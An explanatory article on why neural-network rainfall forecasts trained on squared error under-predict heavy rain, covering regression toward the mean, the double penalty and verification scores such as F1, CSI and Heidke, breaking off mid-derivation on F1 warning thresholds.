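# Why neural networks under-predict heavy rain: regression toward the mean in precipitation models, its scores and its remedies

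## Rainfall, neural forecasts and regression toward the mean

Neural networks now forecast rain for the next hour and for the next two weeks, faster than traditional physical simulations and often with smaller average errors. But many of them forecast light rain too often and heavy rain too seldom, so their maps show less variation than the rain that fell. This is an example of regression toward the mean, which statisticians have known about since the nineteenth century. Predictions made from imperfect information lie closer to the average than the outcomes they predict.

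The South Asian monsoon, which brings India as much as 80% of its yearly rain, is a well-measured example. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, assessed seven AI weather models there: NVIDIA's FourCastNet and FourCastNet-SFNO, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They tested rainfall forecasts only from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, because the other four, as run, did not produce any. They compared these forecasts with the India Meteorological Department's daily rainfall observations for the 2022 and 2024 seasons, which draw on up to 6,995 rain gauges and are mapped to a grid of cells about 25 km across.

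The day-ahead forecasts of total national rainfall tracked the gauges closely from late May to early October, with a slight excess. But in Kerala, the Northeast, Maharashtra, and Uttar Pradesh with Delhi, the models produced too few days above 50 mm and too many days of light to moderate rain. GraphCast fell furthest short on the heaviest days, and AIFS came closest to the gauges. Yet GraphCast had the smallest average error in day-ahead rainfall in all four regions in 2024.

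Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges catch too little rain, which might explain why the forecast totals are slightly high. It can't explain why the forecasts have too few days of heavy rain, because it would also reduce the number of such days the gauges record. The forecast distributions agreed closely with ERA5, the dataset of past weather on which the models trained, so the models may have copied some of the shortfall from it.

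More recent measurements also show models under-predicting heavy rain. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) compared models with satellite rainfall estimates across most of the globe. A version of AIFS trained on squared error produced daily totals above 100 mm at 4% of the observed frequency. ECMWF's physical model, the IFS, reached 17%, and Laxmi, a version of AIFS that the team retrained on satellite rainfall, reached 38%. These figures compare only frequencies, so heavy rain forecast in the wrong place still counts.

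Physical models can have the same fault. In *Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning* (2026), GraphCast forecast six-hour totals of at least 1 mm about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, and totals of at least 20 mm too rarely. ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast also predicted totals of at least 1 mm too often and totals of at least 20 mm too rarely.

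### What makes rainfall an unusual target

Temperature at a given place and season varies on both sides of a typical value, so that value is a sensible guess. Rainfall, by contrast, has a large share of exact zeros, no negative values and a long upper tail, as Hunt (2025) notes in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* The long tail means that very large amounts are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would allow.

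Most values in precipitation data are zero. *How Often Does It Really Rain?*, an analysis of hourly precipitation on a 0.25° grid between 60°N and 60°S, found no precipitation 89% of the time. Over land, precipitation fell about 8% of the time. These figures depend on the measuring interval, because a single wet hour makes the whole day count as wet. Counting by days instead of hours raised the frequency by about 150% on average.

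At the other end, a few events produce much of the precipitation. *Half of the world's annual precipitation falls in just 12 days* (Snider, 2018) reports Angeline Pendergrass and Reto Knutti's analysis of 185 weather stations from 1999 to 2014. At the median station, half of a year's precipitation fell in 12 days and a quarter fell in six.

Radar images show the same imbalance at finer scale. For *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2017) assembled seven years of radar maps around Hong Kong and kept only the rainy days. Even so, 90.25% of the pixels showed less than 0.5 mm of rain per hour, which they label as no rain or hardly noticeable. Only 0.42% reached 30 mm per hour, the level they associate with a rainstorm warning. A network trained on this archive is therefore given about 215 dry or nearly dry pixels for every pixel at that level.

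Rainfall cannot go below zero and has no comparable upper limit, so a handful of downpours raises the average while most values stay at or near zero. The average hour is therefore slightly wet, although hardly any actual hour is like that.

### Three tasks and the networks that perform them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize a loss function, which gives a single number for how far the network's predictions from past inputs are from the observations. For rainfall, the loss function is usually mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predictions and observations. Researchers train networks this way for three different tasks.

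Nowcasting predicts rain from a few minutes to about six hours ahead, mostly from radar. A network takes a short series of recent rain maps and predicts the ones that follow. In the Hong Kong benchmark of Shi and colleagues, the input is five maps taken six minutes apart and the output is the next twenty, or two hours of rain. One common design is the ConvLSTM, which reads the maps in order and updates an internal memory by applying the same small filters at every location. Another is the U-Net, which shrinks an image in steps to capture its broad layout and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. *Beyond MSE* (van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon, 2026), which uses a small U-Net variant, describes the familiar problems of smoothed maps, lost fine structure and too little heavy rain in radar nowcasts.

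Downscaling takes weather data on a coarse grid and estimates rainfall on a finer grid for the same moment, so it involves no forecasting. Hunt's example, over Beijing, uses a U-Net inside a larger generative model to reconstruct rainfall on a 0.25° grid from rainfall on a 1° grid and a map of terrain height. Each coarse value becomes sixteen fine ones. Many arrangements of sixteen values have the same average, so the input only partly determines where the heaviest rain falls.

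Forecasts for days ahead start from the state of the whole atmosphere. GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is a graph neural network, which passes information between linked points on a mesh that covers the globe. It takes two weather states six hours apart, each with 227 variables, including rainfall, at about a million grid points, and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its prediction as input and repeats the step until it reaches ten days. FuXi (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) also forecasts step by step, but it chains three transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh against one another. The first handles days 0 to 5, the second days 5 to 10 and the third days 10 to 15.

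Both systems learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. A reanalysis is convenient for training because it has no gaps. ERA5's rainfall needs more caution than its temperatures or winds because, as Hunt points out, it is output from the physical model, not a direct measurement. Lam and colleagues left precipitation out of their evaluation of GraphCast for a similar reason, citing known biases in ERA5.

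GraphCast's forecast is deterministic, meaning it gives one value for each place and time. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time that together represent a probability distribution. ECMWF's physical ensemble, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has 51 members: one control forecast and 50 with small changes to the starting conditions and the physics. If ten members predict a cloudburst over a town and the rest predict no rain, the forecaster can estimate the chance of a cloudburst at about one in five, which a deterministic forecast cannot express because it gives only one amount.

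### Galton's heights

The statistical idea behind the flattening comes from Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, which compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. Children of both tall and short parents deviated from that average in the same direction as their parents, but on average only two-thirds as far. When the mid-parent height was 3 inches above the average, for example, the children were about 2 inches above it.

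Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, concludes that the effect is statistical, not genetic. Galton attributed it to inheritance, arguing that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are on average ordinary and so dilute the parents' contribution. His own table is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because it also shows regression from children to parents. A man's mid-parent deviates on average only one-third as much as he does, so a man 3 inches above average had parents about 1 inch above it. Dilution by ancestors can't explain this, since parents don't inherit their height from their child.

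The arithmetic is short. Let *r* be the correlation between two quantities, a number that is 1 when they rise together exactly along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The best straight-line prediction of *Y* from *X* has the slope

slope = *r* × (standard deviation of *Y*) / (standard deviation of *X*),

where the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* applies the rule to heights with round numbers: an average of 68.2 inches for parents and children alike, standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches, and a correlation of 0.5. The slope is then 0.7. A parent of 70.2 inches, one standard deviation above average, leads to a predicted child of 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above. The shrinkage factor, in these units, is the correlation itself.

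Galton's two fractions fit the same rule. The slope for predicting children from parents times the slope for predicting parents from children equals *r*². Two-thirds times one-third is two-ninths, so the correlation is about 0.47. This modest correlation explains the shrinkage in both directions without any force pulling people toward the middle.

An imperfect correlation between two measurements is enough to cause regression toward the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* illustrates this with two exams. A very high midterm mark usually reflects both ability and some luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat in full at the final, so the second mark tends to be lower even though the student is no less able. Senn gives an example with simulated blood pressures for 1,000 people, measured twice with no treatment in between and a correlation just under 0.8. The 285 people with high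 readings the first time averaged more than 2 mmHg lower the second time. The population had not changed, because other people had moved from normal readings to high ones.

Regression toward the mean narrows the spread of the predictions, not of the outcomes. The second set of blood pressures had about the same spread as the first, but under the straight-line rule, the standard deviation of the predictions is *r* times that of the outcomes. If a forecaster gives the best average guess every time, the forecasts will therefore vary less than the weather.

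The monsoon result begins to make sense if the current state of the atmosphere takes the place of the parents and tomorrow's rain takes the place of the children. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of all the outcomes that could follow its input. If a storm will drop 40 mm on one of eight neighbouring grid cells, and the input gives no clue which, the average is 5 mm in every cell. The network therefore forecasts light rain in all eight cells, while in reality one gets a downpour and seven stay dry. Averaging has both created the excess of light rain and removed the heavy rain.

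This can't be the whole explanation, because physical models also produce too little heavy rain in the comparisons above, and they do not learn their forecasts by minimising squared error. Researchers disagree about the main cause. Hunt argues that squared error is the wrong training loss for a quantity with so many zeros and so long a tail, and that a better-suited loss would recover much of the missing rain. A second view is that the problem lies in forecasting a single value, because one number cannot represent both a probable dry day and a possible flood, and that models should predict a distribution instead. A third view is that the data and the network are at fault, because heavy events are scarce in the training record, coarse datasets weaken them further, and networks learn broad patterns before fine detail. These positions overlap, and Schmitt and colleagues blame both the loss function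 and the training data.

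## Why training on squared error flattens peaks

Many amounts of rain could follow the same weather map. A deterministic forecast gives only one amount, and the loss function determines which is best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) found that academic forecasters most often use squared error, followed by absolute error, which is the size of the miss without squaring. The best forecast is the average of the possible amounts under squared error and their median under absolute error.

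### Proofs for the mean and the median

Call the rain that follows a given input *Y*, and let *m* be the average of *Y* over all the outcomes that could follow that input. This average is the conditional mean. For any forecast *c*, the error *Y* − *c* equals (*Y* − *m*) + (*m* − *c*). Squaring it and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

E[(*Y* − *c*)²] = E[(*Y* − *m*)²] + 2(*m* − *c*) × E[*Y* − *m*] + (*m* − *c*)²,

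where E stands for the average. The middle term is zero, because *Y* lies above and below its own average by equal amounts overall. The first term does not depend on the forecast. That leaves (*m* − *c*)², which is smallest when *c* = *m*. A network can output a different number for each input, so it reaches the lowest possible loss by giving the conditional mean every time.

For absolute error, raise the forecast from *c* by a tiny amount *d*. The error grows by *d* if the outcome is at or below *c* and shrinks by *d* if the outcome is above it. (The chance that the outcome falls inside the tiny gap vanishes as *d* shrinks.) The expected error therefore changes by

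*d* × [P(*Y* ≤ *c*) − P(*Y* > *c*)],

where P stands for probability. Raising the forecast helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and hurts once more than half lies at or below it. The best forecast is the point in between, the conditional median.

Wherever the chance of rain is below 50%, the median rainfall is zero, however heavy the rain could be. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026), which estimates daily rain over West Africa, uses absolute error plus an extra penalty for underestimates. The absolute-error term still pulls predictions toward the median, and the penalty raises them only for heavy rain.

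### Why even a perfect least-squares forecast varies too little

Suppose a network outputs the exact conditional mean for every input, so that no further training could reduce its expected squared error. Its forecasts will still vary less than the rain. To see why, write *m*(*X*) for the conditional mean given the input *X*, and μ for the overall average. Then *Y* − μ equals (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) + (*m*(*X*) − μ). After squaring and averaging, the cross term drops out, because the first bracket averages zero for every input. The result is the law of total variance:

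Var(*Y*) = Var(*m*(*X*)) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)].

The left side is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the observed rain. The first term on the right is the variance of the perfect forecast, and the second is the average variance of the outcomes that could follow a single input. Unless the input determines the rain exactly, the second term is above zero and the forecast varies less than the rain.

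A bigger network can't fix this. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, prove that when any such uncertainty remains, no deterministic forecast can both minimise mean squared error and match the distribution of the observations. A forecast that matches the distribution must have the same variance as the observations, but the conditional mean, which is the only forecast that minimises the error, varies less.

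### One storm, eight cells and the double penalty

The storm in the earlier example will hit one of eight neighbouring grid cells, all equally likely, with an intensity of 40 mm/h. The table compares three forecasts, with errors summed over the eight cells.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h in every cell | 1,400 | 70 |
| No rain anywhere | 1,600 | 40 |
| 40 mm/h in one guessed cell | 2,800 expected | 70 expected |

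The blurred forecast is off by 35 mm/h in the cell that the storm hits and by 5 mm/h in each of the other seven, so its squared errors sum to 1,225 + 175 = 1,400. A forecast of no rain is off by 40 mm/h in one cell, which scores 40² = 1,600. A forecast that guesses the storm's cell is exactly right one time in eight. The other seven times it is off by 40 mm/h in two cells, which scores 3,200, so its expected score is seven-eighths of 3,200, or 2,800.

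The blurred forecast has the best squared error, although no cell will receive 5 mm/h. Its total is also correct, because eight cells at 5 mm/h add up to the 40 mm/h that falls in one. A model can therefore track India's national rainfall closely and still produce too few days of heavy rain.

Under absolute error, "no rain" wins. Switching to absolute error therefore doesn't bring the storm back. It removes the drizzle as well.

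The guessed storm scores badly because of what meteorologists call the double penalty. A correctly shaped storm in the wrong cell produces one error where the model forecast it and another where it occurred. A forecast with no storm produces only the second error. Haiden and Lledó (2023) point out in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* that the misplaced storm then has twice the absolute error of a flat forecast, although it would be more useful to someone issuing warnings. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* notes that scores comparing forecasts and observations cell by cell also don't account for how far away the storm was, so in the example a miss by one cell produces the same error as a miss by seven.

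A forecaster who is more than 50% sure which cell the storm will hit scores better under either loss by predicting a full-strength storm there than by predicting no rain. But under squared error, predicting the conditional mean scores better than both unless the forecaster is certain.

A large area of rain can overlap with its forecast even when the forecast is slightly misplaced. In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson consider a rain area that covers half of a region. A full-strength forecast must overlap more than three-quarters of the real area to have a lower squared error than a uniform forecast at half strength. For this reason, finer and more realistic versions of the physical models they discuss can score worse than coarse ones. They warn that a forecaster can "hedge" by smoothing the forecast to lower its error.

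The double penalty distorts the evaluation of a physical model without changing its forecasts. But a neural network is often trained to minimize the same score that imposes the penalty, so training smooths its forecasts.

### How much goes missing from the tail

The eight-cell example shows that the blur wins, but not how often a typical forecast will reach an extreme value. For that, assume that forecasts and observations both follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Measure everything as a departure from average, in units of the observed standard deviation. If the forecast has standard deviation *s* and correlation *r* with the observations, the expected squared error is

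*s*² + 1 − 2*rs* = (*s* − *r*)² + 1 − *r*².

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that smoothing is optimal under squared error. For a given correlation, the error is lowest when *s* = *r*. With a correlation of 0.7, the forecast with the lowest error has 70% of the observed standard deviation.

A 1-in-100 event lies 2.326 standard deviations above average. The forecast's standard deviation is 0.7, so it has to be 2.326/0.7 = 3.32 of its standard deviations above average to reach the same level. That happens about once in 2,250 forecasts, so the model forecasts the event about 22 times less often than it occurs.

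Whether this forecast is biased depends on how one selects the cases. Its covariance with the observations, which is the correlation times the two standard deviations, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.49. As with Galton's heights, there are two regression slopes:

- For predicting the forecast from the observation, the slope is 0.49/1² = 0.49. On days when the observation was 3 standard deviations above average, the forecasts were only 1.47 above, on average.
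- For predicting the observation from the forecast, the slope is 0.49/0.7² = 1. On days when the forecast was 1.47 above average, the observations were also 1.47 above, on average.

For the worst observed storms, the model misses about half of each departure from average rainfall. The same model shows no bias when cases are grouped by forecast instead, because the rain that follows a given forecast matches it on average. A test restricted to observed extremes can therefore make even the best possible forecast look bad, a problem known as the "forecaster's dilemma".

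Hydrologists ran into this conflict long before researchers applied deep learning to rainfall. Ciach, Morrissey and Krajewski (2000), in *Conditional Bias in Radar Rainfall Estimation*, found that minimising squared error made radar estimates of strong rain too low, and that removing this bias significantly raised the squared error.

Dividing every departure by 0.7 stretches the forecasts to the full observed spread, so they reach the 1-in-100 level as often as the observations do. By the formula, this raises the squared error by 18%, from 0.51 to 0.60. The stretched forecasts also overshoot, because the observed departures are, on average, only 0.7 times as large as the forecast ones.

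Stretching the forecasts slightly adds little squared error, because the error curve is flat near its minimum. A 5% increase in squared error allows the standard deviation to rise from 0.70 to 0.86. Green and colleagues measured something similar on nine real-world forecasting datasets. Allowing up to 5% more squared error let them choose forecasts that matched the observed distribution more closely, with a median improvement of 17.3%.

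### What carries over to real rain

Rainfall has many zeros and a long upper tail, so it is not Gaussian and the figure of 22 doesn't apply. The true ratio depends on the place, the threshold and how predictable the rain is.

The proofs above for the mean, the median and the variance assume no particular distribution, though for squared error the variance must be finite. The conditional mean therefore minimises expected squared error for rain as well. Hunt objects that squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian errors. This is fair if one treats the loss as a statistical model of forecast errors, since a Gaussian describes those errors poorly for rain.

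The forecasts also remain unbiased at each predicted value, so when a model predicts 10 mm, the observations average 10 mm. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls such forecasts auto-calibrated. The slope of 0.49 carries over only as the slope of the best straight line through a plot of forecasts against observations. With rain the relationship may curve, so in the heaviest storms a model could miss more or less than half of the departure from the mean.

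A weaker result can also replace the figure of 22. For any threshold, such as 20 mm, the conditional mean has on average no more excess rain (the amount above the threshold) than the observations do, because averaging mixes outcomes above the threshold with those below it. The forecast can still pass the threshold too often or too rarely. In the eight-cell example, the blur puts at least 1 mm/h in all eight cells when only one gets it, and at least 20 mm/h in none. GraphCast's six-hour totals had a similar pattern.

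In *Analysis of Conditional Bias in Radar Rainfall Products*, Ciach assumes that rain rates and radar errors both follow long-tailed lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If each has a standard deviation twice its mean, Ciach's formula for the least-squares estimate implies that the average estimate grows as the true rain rate to the power 0.65. When the true rain rate is ten times higher, the average estimate is only about 4.4 times higher.

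A test on satellite data suggests that the variance formula works for real rain. In *Preserving Extremes in Satellite Quantitative Precipitation Estimates*, Guilloteau and Foufoula-Georgiou trained a network to estimate rain over the oceans from microwave measurements. With squared error as the loss, it severely underestimated how often rain exceeded 10 mm/h. They then trained the same network with two losses that also reward a realistic spread and distribution of rain rates. The correlation with the reference data hardly changed (0.77 with squared error, 0.77 and 0.76 with the others), but the mean squared error rose from 12.8 to 14.3 and 14.8, or by 12% and 16%. At a correlation of 0.77, the formula predicts that restoring the full spread will raise the mean squared error by 13%. The formula doesn't require rain rates to follow a bell curve, because it uses only averages, variances and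 the correlation.

### Why the blur grows with lead time

If the storm could reach any of eighty cells instead of eight, the best least-squares forecast falls from 5 mm/h to 0.5 mm/h. Roughly the same thing happens at longer lead times. More outcomes become possible, so the uncertain part of the variance grows and the part the forecast can reproduce shrinks.

Green and colleagues measured this in a simulated random system, running it 1,000 times from each starting point. The share of the variance that could not be predicted from the starting point was 5% at 20 steps ahead, 57% at 100 and 87% at 200. By the law of total variance, the standard deviation of the forecast with the lowest squared error was about 97%, 66% and 36% of the observed one.

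In the atmosphere, small features blur first. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, calculate the squared error of a forecast wave that has the right height *A* but the wrong position:

mean squared error = *A*² × [1 − cos(2π × shift / wavelength)].

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of *A*²/2, so once the shift exceeds a sixth of the wavelength, a forecast without the wave scores better than one with a full-strength wave in the wrong place. A 50 km shift causes almost no error for a wave 8,000 km long, but for a 200 km wave it causes an error of *A*², twice that of leaving the wave out. Position errors grow with lead time, so the blur spreads to longer waves. Skok and Lledó (2024) note in *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* that after enough days, whole cyclones and fronts can be far enough out of place for the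 double penalty to apply to them.

Garg and colleagues also ran ten AI weather models for up to 15 days. The seven trained on squared error kept nearly all the fine detail on day 1. By day 5, they had lost more than half of the energy in waves of about 500 km, and by day 15 this loss of energy had reached waves of about 1,300 km. The three models trained with other loss functions kept their fine detail. The study measured the large-scale flow about 5 km above the ground, not rain. The models also differ in their data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss function.

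Radar nowcasts of storms blur within minutes. The U-Net forecasts in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* (2026) already had too little fine detail 8 minutes ahead, and the shortfall grew at 31, 62 and 85 minutes. A simpler method, which estimates how the radar echoes are moving and shifts the latest image to match, generally kept more detail, although its forecasts also drifted away from the observed pattern with time. This method moves one image instead of averaging over many possible ones.

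The length of the forecasts used in training also affects how smooth the output is. Researchers can train GraphCast on a single six-hour step or on a chain of them. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) reports that GraphCast's fine scales became smoother as training continued, and that the smoothing increased markedly between the versions trained on two-day and three-day forecasts. The forecast patterns also matched the real ones better, so training added some skill as well as smoothing.

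At very long lead times, the input no longer improves the forecast, and the conditional mean approaches the long-term average, as *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) shows for chaotic systems. For rain, this means the forecast is a little rain every day.

### Noisy inputs and underfitting

Forecasts can also be too flat because of regression dilution, which comes from measurement errors in the inputs. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives it for a straight line, using examples from astronomy. Suppose an outcome depends exactly on some quantity, but the instrument measures that quantity with random error. The errors spread the inputs out and leave the outcomes where they were, so the fitted line is too shallow. Its slope is the true slope multiplied by

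1 / [1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²],

where σ_error is the standard deviation of the measurement errors and σ_true that of the true inputs. If the two are equal, the fitted slope is half the true one.

Neural networks have the same problem. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), Ting trained a small network on 1,000 noisy points from the line *y* = 2*x*. The slope of its predictions was about 0.9 of the true slope when the true inputs varied three times as much as the errors, 0.5 when the two varied equally, and 0.1 when the true inputs varied only 0.3 times as much. More data would not help, because the formula doesn't involve the number of examples. Penalising large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, made no difference either.

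Errors in the outcomes, by contrast, leave the expected slope unchanged, as Ting shows, but they scatter the outcomes around the line, so the predictions vary less than the outcomes. Unpredictable rain acts like this scatter, so a least-squares forecast that lacked some relevant inputs would be too smooth even if the instruments measured the other inputs perfectly.

A line with a shallow slope predicts best when new inputs are as noisy as the training inputs, but it is too shallow when they are more accurate. With errors as large as the signal, Ting's network learns roughly *y* = *x* instead of *y* = 2*x*. Given an exact input of 4, it would predict about 4, when the true outcome is 8. The conditional mean does not have this bias. A rain model trained on poor measurements and then run on better ones could have the same bias, and retraining it on the better measurements would help.

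Underfitting means that the network has not learned everything it could from its inputs. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) separates the two sources of error:

mean squared error = E[(forecast − conditional mean)²] + irreducible error.

Better training or a better network can reduce the first term but not the second. If a poorly trained network in the Gaussian example shrinks its forecasts to a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 0.7, with the correlation still at 0.7, its squared error is 0.63 instead of 0.51. For a given forecast, the observations now depart from average by twice as much as the forecast does, on average. The forecasts are therefore biased even if one selects the cases by forecast, and comparing them with the observations that followed would reveal the bias.

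That check doesn't catch every underfitted network. A model that predicts the long-term average rainfall every day passes it, because the observations match the forecast on average, even though the model makes no use of the day's weather. For auto-calibrated forecasts, the mean squared error equals the variance of the observations minus the variance of the forecasts, so the forecast that varies more has the lower error. To show that a flat forecast is as good as its inputs allow, researchers therefore have to show that no other model can extract more information from the same inputs.

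## How flattened peaks show up in accuracy, F1 and other scores

A model can have a low squared error and still miss most downpours. People who issue flood warnings need to know whether the model forecast heavy rain in the places that got it. To check this, forecasters turn rain maps into yes-or-no events and count how often forecast and observation agree. Missed heavy rain shows up in some of the scores they calculate from these counts but not in others. F1, one of the most popular scores, can even rise when a model forecasts far too much rain.

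### From a rain map to four counts

Choose a threshold, such as 20 mm/h, and mark each grid cell "yes" if its rain reaches the threshold and "no" if it doesn't. Do this for the forecast map and for the observed map. Each cell then belongs to one of four groups:

- a hit (*H*), where both maps have the event;
- a false alarm (*A*), where only the forecast has it;
- a miss (*M*), where only the observations have it;
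- a correct negative (*N*), where neither has it.

These scores depend only on which side of the threshold the amounts fall. At this threshold, a forecast of 19 mm/h counts as a "no", just like a forecast of zero, so a storm that the network flattens from 40 to 19 mm/h becomes a miss. The same forecast would be a hit at a threshold of 10 mm/h.

The classic example of what can go wrong is Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts. In 1884 Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. The table gives the usual scores for Finley's forecasts and for two alternatives that need no knowledge of the weather: dropping about half his tornado warnings at random, and never forecasting a tornado.

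| Score | Formula | Finley | Half the warnings dropped | Never a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*H* + *N*) / all forecasts | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Recall | *H* / (*H* + *M*) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Precision | *H* / (*H* + *A*) | 0.28 | 0.27 | undefined |
| F1 | 2*H* / (2*H* + *A* + *M*) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | *H* / (*H* + *A* + *M*) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0 |
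| Frequency bias | (*H* + *A*) / (*H* + *M*) | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0 |

Recall is the share of observed events that the forecaster predicted, and precision is the share of warnings that came true. Meteorologists call recall the probability of detection and often report one minus precision as the false alarm ratio.

### Why accuracy favours silence

Finley reported only accuracy, the percentage of his forecasts that were correct. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy": forecasting no tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley's forecasts.

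Withdrawing all 100 tornado warnings raises accuracy because it loses 28 hits but turns 72 false alarms into correct negatives, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. In general, a warning improves expected accuracy only if the event is more likely than not. Forecasters can seldom be that sure of a tornado in a given district or a cloudburst in a given grid cell, so a forecaster who never issues a warning usually scores the highest accuracy. Absolute error favours a dry forecast for the same reason.

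A model can have high accuracy for heavy rain without ever forecasting any, because heavy rain is rare. In the French radar archive that Bouget, Béréziat and colleagues (2021) used for training in *Fusion of Rain Radar Images and Wind Forecasts*, only 1.2% of pixels reach 2.5 mm/h. A model that never forecasts that much rain would be 98.8% accurate at that threshold on this archive.

The column with half the warnings dropped comes from Stephenson (2000), *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, which Stephenson attributes mostly to the sparse network of observers. Frequency bias compares only the number of warnings with the number of reported tornadoes, so issuing each warning only if a coin landed heads would have brought it down to about 1. This would also have raised accuracy, even though a coin toss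 has no connection to tornadoes and would have removed half of the hits.

### F1, CSI and two scores that allow for chance

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. CSI is older than F1. Gilbert proposed it as the "ratio of verification" in his 1884 reply to Finley, and computer scientists know it as the Jaccard index. Neither score uses correct negatives, so the many dry cells a model gets right don't raise its score.

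Papers often report both, as if they were two pieces of evidence, but each determines the other. Adding 1 to CSI gives

1 + CSI = (2*H* + *A* + *M*) / (*H* + *A* + *M*),

and dividing 2 CSI by this gives

2 CSI / (1 + CSI) = 2*H* / (2*H* + *A* + *M*) = F1.

F1 rises whenever CSI does, so the two scores rank models in the same order if both come from the same pooled counts. The rankings can differ if each score is averaged over separate storms. Suppose one model has a CSI of 0 in one storm and 0.6 in another, and a second model has 0.29 in both. The first has the higher average CSI (0.30 against 0.29), but the second has the higher average F1 (0.45 against 0.375).

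The Heidke and Matthews scores do use correct negatives, and they are zero for forecasts that do no better than chance:

Heidke = 2(*HN* − *AM*) / [(*H* + *M*)(*M* + *N*) + (*H* + *A*)(*A* + *N*)]

Matthews = (*HN* − *AM*) / √[(*H* + *A*)(*H* + *M*)(*N* + *A*)(*N* + *M*)]

The Heidke score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the forecaster achieved. Random warnings, issued as often as Finley's, would have been right 94.7% of the time. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, which is 36% of the way from 94.7% to 100%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a set of worked examples from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes this as a 36% improvement. The Matthews score is the ordinary correlation between the forecasts and the observations when "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. Finley's is 0.38.

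These scores also originated in the nineteenth century. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed the square of the Matthews score in response to Finley and later derived the Heidke formula, but added that nobody should think it had "any scientific value". According to Murphy, later researchers rediscovered some of the measures from this dispute, and forecasters still use them widely, generally under names given after 1900.

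### Scoring the eight-cell storm

The storm that drops 40 mm/h on one of eight equally likely cells shows how flattening a forecast affects its scores. The table pools the counts over many such storms and uses a threshold of 20 mm/h in every column except the last.

| Forecast | Accuracy | F1 | Frequency bias | Heidke | F1 at 1 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h in every cell | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
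| No rain anywhere | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 mm/h in one guessed cell | 0.78 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 20 mm/h in every cell | 0.125 | 0.22 | 8 | 0 | 0.22 |

At 20 mm/h the blurred forecast scores the same as a dry one. It has one miss and seven correct negatives, which gives it the joint highest accuracy and the lowest possible F1. The guessed storm is right once in eight tries, so over eight storms it has one hit, seven false alarms, seven misses and 49 correct negatives, for an F1 of 2/16.

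Over-forecasting alone can improve F1. Forecasting 20 mm/h everywhere catches every storm but gives seven false alarms for each one, so it warns eight times as often as storms occur. Its F1 of 2/9 is still the highest of the forecasts at this threshold, although its squared error (3,200) is the largest.

The Heidke score is zero in every row, which is fair because none of the four forecasts contains any information about which cell the storm will hit. But unlike frequency bias, the Heidke score doesn't distinguish a forecast with no heavy rain from one with eight times too much.

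At a threshold of 1 mm/h, the blurred forecast scores better than the guessed storm. It predicts rain in the right cell and in seven wrong ones, so it has the same number of hits and false alarms as a forecast of heavy rain everywhere. Scoring these forecasts only at a low threshold would make the blurred one look better than the realistic one.

### Warn at half of the best F1

How sure should a forecaster be before warning, if the aim is the highest F1? Let *W* be the number of warnings so far and *O* the number of observed events. Since *W* = *H* + *A* and *O* = *H* + *M*, the formula for F1 becomes

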